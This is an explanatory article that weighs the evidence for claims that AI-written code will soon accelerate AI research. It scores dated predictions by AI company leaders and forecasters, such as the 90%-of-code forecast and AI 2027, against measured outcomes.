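# Will AI automation of software bring a transformative acceleration within months? The claims, their track record and the evidence

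## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

The companies that build the most capable AI models use those models to write much of their own software. Leaders of these companies, and some independent forecasters, expect this to speed up AI research, which will produce better AI, which will speed up the research again. They expect this loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, to bring general AI and mass job replacement within months or a few years. One detailed statement of the case is *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *When AI builds itself* said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

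Most of the evidence concerns agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Given a bug to fix, an agent reads the code, changes it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *How agents are transforming work* (2026) that agents can work on their own for minutes or hours, whereas chatbot exchanges tend to be short.

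Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. In SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, a model is given an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and it succeeds if its change fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to near the ceiling in two years. Scores that close to the ceiling no longer distinguish good models from better ones. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

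In December 2026 the strongest models can take a loosely described software problem, find the cause, write a fix and test it. In an example from Anthropic, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude tried one setting after another until it found the faulty one. This took about two hours, when such work would normally take two to three days. Success on any given task is still far from certain. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures for October, agents working without human help finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. Those figures were up from 23% and 13% in March, though researchers also changed what they delegated in between. The models' judgment lags behind their coding. When METR asked models to design new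 AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Five links

The claim is easier to test in pieces. It has five links, and each can hold while the next one fails.

1. AI writes most code. People still decide what to build, and they review the result.
2. AI does software engineering from start to finish. It takes a goal, chooses a design, builds and tests the software and keeps it running, and nobody has to rescue it along the way.
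3. AI research speeds up. Laboratories find out sooner which ideas make models better.
4. AI improves faster at all kinds of work, including work where nobody can check the answer automatically.
5. Jobs and the economy change quickly.

The parts of a software project that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose writing code takes half of an engineer's week and AI makes it ten times faster. The week's work then goes about 1.8 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the week's work would go only twice as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck as agents produced more of it.

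Research involves more than engineering. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and notes that current benchmarks mainly test the software part. It also treats the extent of automation and its effect on AI progress as separate quantities that need separate measurements. Experiments also need computing power, which faster coding does not provide. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI described how its own researchers use agents. Code output and experiment counts were rising, but the company expected the overall pace of progress to rise by less, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents produced.

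Faster research might also improve models unevenly. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The main uncertainty in the fourth link is how far progress on checkable work carries over to other work.

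The last link depends on people and institutions as much as on models. Favaro and Clark, who think full self-improvement is plausible, say that achieving it would not by itself imply an immediate change in industry, society or markets. However intelligent AI becomes, finding out what a drug does over decades of use will still take decades, and elections will still follow constitutional schedules.

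### Evidence that slides along the chain

Public discussion often treats evidence for an early link as evidence for a later one. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges and that engineers ship about eight times as much code as before 2025, and gave the authors' view that this trajectory leads towards self-improving AI. Both figures describe who writes code and how much of it. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Anthropic also has evidence closer to research, such as a project in which agents designed every experiment themselves, and that evidence deserves more weight on the question of self-improvement than line counts.

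Changing a single phrase can make a measure of AI usage read like a measure of research. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation used "3.1 agent-workdays of effort" for each workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent achieves anything. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) opens with the statement that agents produce more than three days of "research output" per human day, and quotes OpenAI's original wording further down.

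The best-known case is METR's time-horizon chart. METR paid experts to do software tasks, timed them, and had models attempt the same tasks. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that enthusiasts used the chart to argue that artificial general intelligence was close, by which the article means machines able to do most of what a skilled person can do. It also reports that chief executives changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* finds that posts sharing the chart imply or state that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR had measured performance on programming and AI research tasks, not effects on jobs. Derek Thompson's essay on misreadings of the chart quotes Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, as saying that people were "reading too much into the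 graph".

Sceptics have also drawn broad conclusions from narrow evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster, and some critics took this as proof that the whole coding revolution was hype. The trial tested particular developers with the tools of that time, so it could not establish what later models would do, just as a chart of rising task lengths cannot establish what will happen to employment. METR's follow-up in early 2026 put the likely effect at a speed-up of about 20%.

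### Uplift and acceleration

Much of the confusion is between uplift and acceleration, partly because people write both as "2x". Uplift is how many times faster a person or team does a specified kind of work with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a specified earlier period.

Estimates of uplift vary greatly with the question asked. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI at work, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but put the increase in the value of that work at only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for such a gap is that AI makes it easy to take on low-value tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. In a March 2026 Anthropic poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was 4 times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

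Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response by an AI safety group, lists four things that a figure of this kind could mean:

- AI is worth as much as having every employee work 4 times as fast at everything, meetings and thinking included.
- AI is worth as much as having 4 times as many employees of the same quality.
- Last week's work would have taken 4 times as long without AI.
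- AI did some large fraction of the work, such as 75% of the lines of code.

Having four times as many people helps much less than having the same people work four times as fast, because the larger group must divide the work and coordinate. Last week's work includes jobs that staff took on only because AI made them take less effort.

Even on the most generous meaning, an uplift speeds up AI progress by less than it speeds up staff. In Redwood Research's rough model, the speed of research equals labour speed to the power 0.55 multiplied by experiment compute (the computing power used to test ideas) to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, staff who work 4 times as fast give 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times the research speed. In the model, better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the remaining third, which AI labour does not speed up. Overall progress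 therefore goes about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓), and staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double it. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, the same fourfold uplift makes overall progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast.

A count of code is even less direct evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. But if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, coding agents give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2 in every standard economic model that Kwa tried, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

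For the same reason, an acceleration that looks modest can be important. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls progress that runs 1.7 times as fast because of AI a much bigger deal than employees who are 1.7 times as productive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, and this figure refers to progress rather than employee productivity. A claim of acceleration also needs to specify a baseline and a cause. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The policy also requires that AI's own contribution plausibly explain the change, so a laboratory that doubled its pace by buying more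 chips would not meet the threshold.

### Two readings of "within months"

A forecast that AI will transform the world "within months" can mean that the acceleration begins within months, or that its effects are complete within months. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, dates the two separately. Patel thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers could be a couple of months or a couple of years away, and expects AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. A headline that combined "months" from the first forecast with "every field" from the second would misstate Patel's view.

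Self-improvement may have no clear first day, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that it is still useful to talk about a point when it has plainly begun, with people less and less involved and each advance bringing the next one sooner. Mowshowitz also separates the time until an AI has some ability from the time until that ability changes anything in the physical world.

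How soon the acceleration is completed after it begins depends on whether it compounds. If the pace of progress doubles and stays there, ten years of progress at the old rate still takes five years. If each improvement raises the pace again, the remaining time can shrink dramatically, and Cotra reckons that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Evidence that the pace has already risen therefore strongly supports the claim that the acceleration is beginning, but supports the claim that it will soon be complete only to the extent that there is reason to expect compounding.

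Informed people disagree. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counts AI pioneers and proven forecasters among those who take the full claim seriously. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that this feedback loop is strong enough to cause runaway acceleration.

### How much an indicator is worth

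Many observations in this debate would occur whether the claim was true or false. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports the claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 should not change confidence in the claim, and the higher the ratio is above 1, the more the observation should increase that confidence.

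Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, so it is true in 20 of 100 possible worlds. An indicator that appears with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false would appear in 18 of those 20 worlds and in 48 of the other 80. The claim is true in 18 of the 66 worlds with the indicator, so seeing it should raise the person's belief from 20% to about 27%. A second indicator, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, would appear in 12 worlds where the claim is true and 8 where it is false, so seeing it instead should raise belief from 20% to 60%.

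| Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the indicator appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 60% | 10% |

When an indicator would almost certainly appear if the claim were true, its absence is strong evidence against the claim, even if its presence is only weak evidence for it. The share of code that AI writes is probably such an indicator. A company that sells a coding agent will have its staff use it whether or not research is speeding up, so a high share adds little support for the claim of acceleration, though a share stuck at 5% would have been strong evidence against it.

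The ratio also depends on which link is in question. A high share of AI-written code is nearly conclusive evidence that AI writes most code, but has a ratio close to 1 for the claim that employment is about to change. A flattering number is weaker evidence than it appears if the company would have released one whether or not the claim was true, and would have kept quiet about an unflattering one. Indicators with a common cause are not independent evidence. For example, lines of code per engineer and the share of code that AI writes both rise when engineers have agents write their code, so someone who has already taken account of one should change their view only a little on learning the other.

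## Dated predictions by company leaders and how they turned out

Several of the dates that leaders of AI companies set for their predictions have now passed. Whether a prediction came true often depends on how it is read, so each one below gets two scores. The strict score requires the prediction to have come true in its plain sense by the stated date. The lenient score allows a narrower subject or a looser measure if the wording supports it.

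### Ninety percent of the code

The best-documented case is a prediction that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Asked whether AI would make people more productive or put them out of work, Amodei pointed to programming as the field where AI was moving fastest. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

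Amodei added that a programmer would still have to decide what the program was for, settle the overall design, fit it to other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He said AI would make people more productive while they still did those parts, but he expected it to take them over eventually. Later accounts left out much of this. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming...*, quoted the twelve-month prediction correctly, but a photo caption in the article changed "may" to "will".

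Amodei named no company and was answering a question about employment in general, so the plain reading of his prediction covers all professional software. On that reading, it failed by a wide margin. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories was "probably all written by software". ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development...* checked the claim after six months and found nothing close to 90%, while noting that AI's share across whole industries is hard to count. According to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, a January 2026 study in *Science* attributed about 29% of American Python functions on GitHub to AI. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, had responded to Amodei within a day by predicting 20–30%, which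 was much more accurate for the industry as a whole.

On the lenient reading, the prediction is about Anthropic's own code. A commenter in *Dario Amodei*, a forum thread on the prediction, doubted that this reading was lenient, since AI's share of code might be highest at companies that write routine, repetitive software. The commenter also noted that Anthropic had special reasons to use its own product, and the published figures do show a far higher share at Anthropic than at Microsoft or Google.

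In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many teams", and "not uniformly". News reports repeated the claim that the prediction was true but mostly left out the qualification.

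Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim that month, using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into codebases that colleagues use or customers depend on. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than 50% if scripts that are run once and thrown away were also counted. Redwood Research concluded that the prediction had failed and that Amodei should have said so, but added that anyone who read his whole exchange with Benioff would get a roughly correct picture.

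Redwood Research also tried to estimate the size of the miss. Amodei's "three to six months" suggests a middle estimate of about four and a half months and perhaps a 65% chance of success within six. Redwood Research expected the real figure to be nine to fifteen months. It had predicted a miss, and guessed that if it had put probabilities on the possible dates, it would have outscored Amodei by a little over one bit. A one-bit lead means having given the actual outcome twice the probability. For example, if Amodei's words implied a 35% chance of missing the six-month mark, a forecaster who put that chance at 70% would have gained exactly one bit when September passed.

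The share has since risen, though the figures do not all measure the same thing.

| What counts | 2025 | January 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software | Over 25% at Google, 20–30% at Microsoft | About 29% of US Python functions on GitHub | Claude Code alone made 4.5% of public changes on GitHub |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October (Redwood Research's estimate) | 70–90% | Over 80% |
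| Anthropic's code including scripts and experiments | Nearer 90% than 50% in October (Redwood Research's estimate) | No separate figure | 90% or more |

The GitHub figure for 2026 comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code...*. It covers a single product, so the share for all AI tools must be higher. The January range for Anthropic could include code that a person largely wrote, because Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* describes it as code written "with Claude Code assistance".

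The May 2026 figure is stricter, because it counts merged lines that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. It is also conservative, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the unattributed lines include code that other programs generated automatically. If people typed fewer than about 9% of merged lines, Claude wrote at least 90% of the code that people and Claude produced between them. So the Anthropic-only version of the prediction may have come true by May 2026, fourteen months after Amodei made it and within the range Redwood Research had given.

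The twelve-month prediction is harder to prove wrong, because "may" allows for either outcome. In early 2026 AI was writing most of Anthropic's code but not essentially all of it. Daring Fireball's blog post *Claim Chowder* (2026) concludes that Amodei was wrong mainly in being too simplistic. The blogger had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it.

The starting point also matters in judging Amodei's prediction. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's merged code. Amodei was predicting that this share would rise to nearly all of it in half a year. It rose to about half in seven months, which missed the target, but few outsiders in March 2025 would have expected that large a rise.

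### Why the share of code is a poor measure

AI's share of code is a percentage of lines, and lines differ greatly in value. If an engineer writes 100 lines of a difficult algorithm and has an agent add 900 lines to chart the results, AI has written 90% of the code, even though the engineer might have managed without the charts. Redwood Research thinks that easily produced, low-value code like this often inflates AI's share.

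Anthropic's own numbers are consistent with this. At the company's eightfold rate, an engineer who merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024 would merge 800 in the spring of 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of them, it would have written 640 lines, more than six times the engineer's earlier output. Even if Claude took over all of the old work, most of its lines must be code that nobody used to write, or longer ways of writing the same thing. Some of the extra code is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

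AI's measured share of code also depends on the stage at which the code is counted. Agents draft far more code than anyone keeps, and researchers write many scripts to run a single experiment. Counting those scripts raises AI's share without showing how much of the lasting software it wrote, but excluding them ignores real research work. Redwood Research made two estimates for the same company in October 2025, one of about 50% and one nearer 90%.

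The share of code written by AI also doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A developer commenting on the forum version of *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* said that Claude wrote more than 90% of their lines, but mostly as "a more heavily automated keyboard", and did something interesting on its own perhaps 10% of the time.

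Somebody must also check the code AI writes. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told NPR in October 2025 that an engineer should review every line. The article also quotes the independent AI researcher Simon Willison, who found it plausible that AI could write a high percentage of code but expected the process to need at least as many people as before. By June 2026 Anthropic was using an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change. The company calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so people or other tests would have had to find the rest.

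For these reasons, AI can write a high share of a company's code while speeding up the work only modestly. In the autumn of 2025, when Claude probably wrote most of Anthropic's merged code, staff estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. In January 2026, when Claude's share was 70–90%, engineers were merging 67% more pull requests (proposed changes of any size) a day than before. Around the same time, Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that coding models gave a "total factor speed up" of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

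One reader of Redwood Research's analysis objected that if engineers hold AI-written code to the usual standard before merging it, then code that is 90% AI-written should mean at least a fourfold gain, unless quality has collapsed. The early evidence went against this argument, but the March 2026 poll in which Anthropic's research staff put their uplift at about fourfold is more favourable to it. The relationship between the share of code written by AI and the speed of work probably changes as agents take on whole tasks, which is another reason not to infer one from the other.

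Amodei accepts much of this criticism. In the interview with Patel, Amodei called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion" and listed harder ones in order. The next is 100% of lines, which Amodei considers a big step in productivity because a person no longer has to stop and write the last tenth. After that comes 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks. A 90% fall in demand for software engineers comes later still. Amodei expects that too, but complains that people took the March 2025 prediction to be about jobs.

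### Other predictions that have come due

On an earnings call in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said that 2025 would be the year of an AI engineer with the abilities "of around a good mid-level engineer". He hoped Meta would be the company to build it. According to Anthropic, a junior engineer carries out a task that someone else has specified, whereas a more experienced one takes a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the approach.

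By that standard, Zuckerberg's prediction was too early. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. The exact figures deserve some caution because another Claude model judged success and the mix of tasks changed over time. The size of the rise still suggests that an agent with roughly the abilities Zuckerberg described arrived some months after his deadline, and at a different company.

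Zuckerberg made a vaguer prediction in April 2025, that AI would "maybe" do half the development on one project within the next year. He did not say how to measure that. Half the lines of code would have been a modest target by April 2026, judging by Anthropic's experience, but half of the combined design, coding, testing and review work would have been demanding.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger is still collecting evidence on this prediction in *The Wire* (2026), its log of news that bears on such forecasts. Companies did use agents in 2025, most visibly for programming. Agents changed output at Anthropic, but AI's share of code stayed far lower at most other companies. The prediction did not fail outright, because Altman said only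 that these changes might happen.

An older prediction did better. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within about three years people would find it hard to tell an AI from a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. In 2026 Patel said that Amodei had been right. But Patel was dissatisfied, because he had assumed that a system able to do this could also automate large parts of white-collar work, which was not part of Amodei's prediction.

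In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew a conclusion about employment from a prediction about AI's ability. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, who use AI for part of their work. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals, regulators and patients all have a say in who does it.

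Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. That did not happen. Even Amodei, whose forecasts are among the most aggressive, told Patel in early 2026 that AI was not "basically at AGI", and that if a data centre full of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know.

### Predictions still open

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei predicted that AI might be doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. A few weeks later, he told Patel he estimated that end-to-end coding would take one to two years, which moves the date to 2027 or early 2028.

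Anthropic's recent figures suggest that the later date is the better guess. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. Claude worked fully autonomously on none of it. Research is broader than software engineering, so the Davos prediction could still come true on a generous reading of "most". If it slips by the same factor as the 90% prediction, which took two to three times as long as Amodei's middle estimate, end-to-end software engineering would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That estimate is weak because it relies on one earlier miss, but it agrees with what Amodei told Patel.

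Anthropic made the most ambitious official prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei defines this as an AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Speaking for himself at the Council on Foreign Relations that month, he estimated two to four years, with 70 or 80% confidence. By early 2026 he had a 50/50 hunch that it would take one to three years and was 90% confident that it would happen within ten.

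Redwood Research made the company's prediction testable. Under its criteria, powerful AI should be able to automate AI research almost completely, do nearly all the remote work of a scientific laboratory, and do most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction fails if AI obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027. In late 2025, Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because it required much faster progress than existing trends.

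Part of that reasoning is now out of date. Redwood Research expected the trend in time horizons to reach 16 hours, at 50% reliability, by the end of 2026. By June, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. AI also appears to meet one item in Amodei's definition, proving unsolved theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released manuscripts that reportedly solve hundreds of open mathematical questions, including a claimed proof of Barnette's conjecture, according to AI Forecast Ledger.

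Redwood Research worked out a schedule of what would have to happen first if Anthropic was right. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, and Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in that month's poll. By September, agents would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months, and by December they would do practically all research engineering. In August, Claude led only a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and none of it ran without people. Anthropic was therefore behind the schedule on autonomy, although its staff reported being ahead of it on speed.

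Predictions about jobs will take longer to settle. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, so the final deadline is in 2030. Two months later the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz summarised the claim without the time frame, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2025). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. Because his prediction is about tasks, it could come true without employment falling.

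OpenAI has set goals rather than made forecasts. It aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first date has passed, and whether OpenAI met that goal depends on what one expects of an intern. Its agents finished a little under half of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours. In January 2026, Cherny predicted that most of the software industry would see figures like Anthropic's "in the coming months", but he gave no firm deadline.

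| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Test | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | AI hard to tell from an educated person for an hour | 2026 | Ordinary conversation | Probably right | Right |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI engineer at mid-level | End of 2025 | Succeeds at open-ended tasks | Missed | Right some months late |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce and change company output | End of 2025 | Measurable change at companies | Missed for most companies | Right for some software teams |
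| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June–September 2025 | Share of all code | Missed by far | Missed at Anthropic, perhaps reached by May 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Share of all code | Missed by far | Close on some Anthropic teams |
| Krishna, March 2025 | AI writes 20–30% of code, not 90% | None given | Share of all code | About right in January 2026 | Far too low for Anthropic |
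| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI does maybe half of one project's development | April 2026 | None given | Impossible to score | Plausible if lines count |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Early 2027 | Automates AI research | Not yet due, behind schedule | Apparently met for some mathematics |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 2026–2030 | Employment | Not yet due | Not yet due |
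| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all software engineering | July 2026–January 2027 | Whole tasks without rescue | Not met by August 2026 | Still possible for "most" |

### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

Most of these misses were about timing. The abilities that Amodei and Zuckerberg described for 2025 appeared in 2026, first inside a company that builds the models, whose staff have early access to them and strong reasons to use them. Predictions about how software gets written have done better than the inferences people drew from them about employment. This record is a poor guide to the predictions that are still open. AI was already getting better at writing code quickly when Amodei put a date on it, and a computer can test much of the result, whereas replacing half of entry-level staff would depend on thousands of employers.

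Everyone in the table leads a company that sells AI or spends heavily on it. Claiming that AI will soon do most programming helps them sell coding tools and raise money, so the claim alone is only weak evidence that it will happen. ITPro makes the same complaint about vendors in general. Redwood Research complains more specifically that Amodei had reason to make his prediction look true and did not clearly withdraw it once it had failed. That matters more at Anthropic than at most companies, because its plans for avoiding catastrophe rely on people believing what it says about its models.

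Anthropic's informal statements about how much of its code AI writes have exceeded its measurements. Amodei gave Benioff a figure of 90% when AI had probably written about half of the merged code. In October 2025, Cherny declined to give NPR a percentage because the company was still working on a precise one. In January 2026 he wrote that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a spokesperson put it at 70–90%. In June the company explained that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experiments, while its count of merged lines came to just over 80%. Different definitions therefore account for part of the gap. Redwood Research advises trusting precise claims in formal documents, where more people check them, and discounting remarks made on stage.

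Company leaders still have useful inside knowledge. Amodei could see how quickly colleagues were adopting Claude Code while outsiders were looking at products released months earlier. His estimate of a 15–20% speed-up deserves particular weight because it worked against his interest. It was much less impressive than the share of AI-written code that Anthropic was reporting at the time, and a company bent on hype would have had little reason to volunteer it.

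Anthropic has published the earliest official date for powerful AI, but it does not bet its survival on large economic effects following immediately. Patel asked why the company was not buying as much computing power as it could if it expected a country's worth of geniuses within a couple of years. Amodei answered that Anthropic has to commit to data centres a year or two ahead, and could go bankrupt if revenue then grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. He was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it, allowing for a delay of one or two years or, at a stretch, five.

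## The record of forecasters and skeptics

Since early 2025, most people who made forecasts with specific dates and had no AI product to sell have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who read a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

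Todd also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might well arrive by 2030. Critics accused the article of believing company hype, but its figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 turned out too low. Todd took part in the debate, so Todd's ranking is weaker evidence than forecasts with exact numbers and dates.

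### Grading *AI 2027*

The most detailed predictions came from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's numerical predictions for its first year.

Each quantity received a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that it moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared. The scenario predicted a valuation of $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months to reach it, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

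Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58–66%. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered these figures a worse indicator.

The scenario was furthest off on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The uplift from AI in the companies' own software research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had decided that their starting figure was too high. Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the underlying model.

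In the scenario, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would start after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end after about 51, in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they added that the pace was about 75% based on newer data, which would mean August 2027 to the end of 2028 with no allowance for a slowdown.

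A fairly good grade for the 2025 predictions is only weak evidence that the 2027 predictions will come true. The early predictions mostly extend existing trends, whereas the later ones depend on AI speeding up its own development. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 could have predicted the same benchmark scores for 2025.

### Surveys with known answers

A survey by AI Digest, which explains AI to the public, shows that this did happen. AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and the research group Epoch AI analysed the results.

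| Question | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: bug reports | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
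| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

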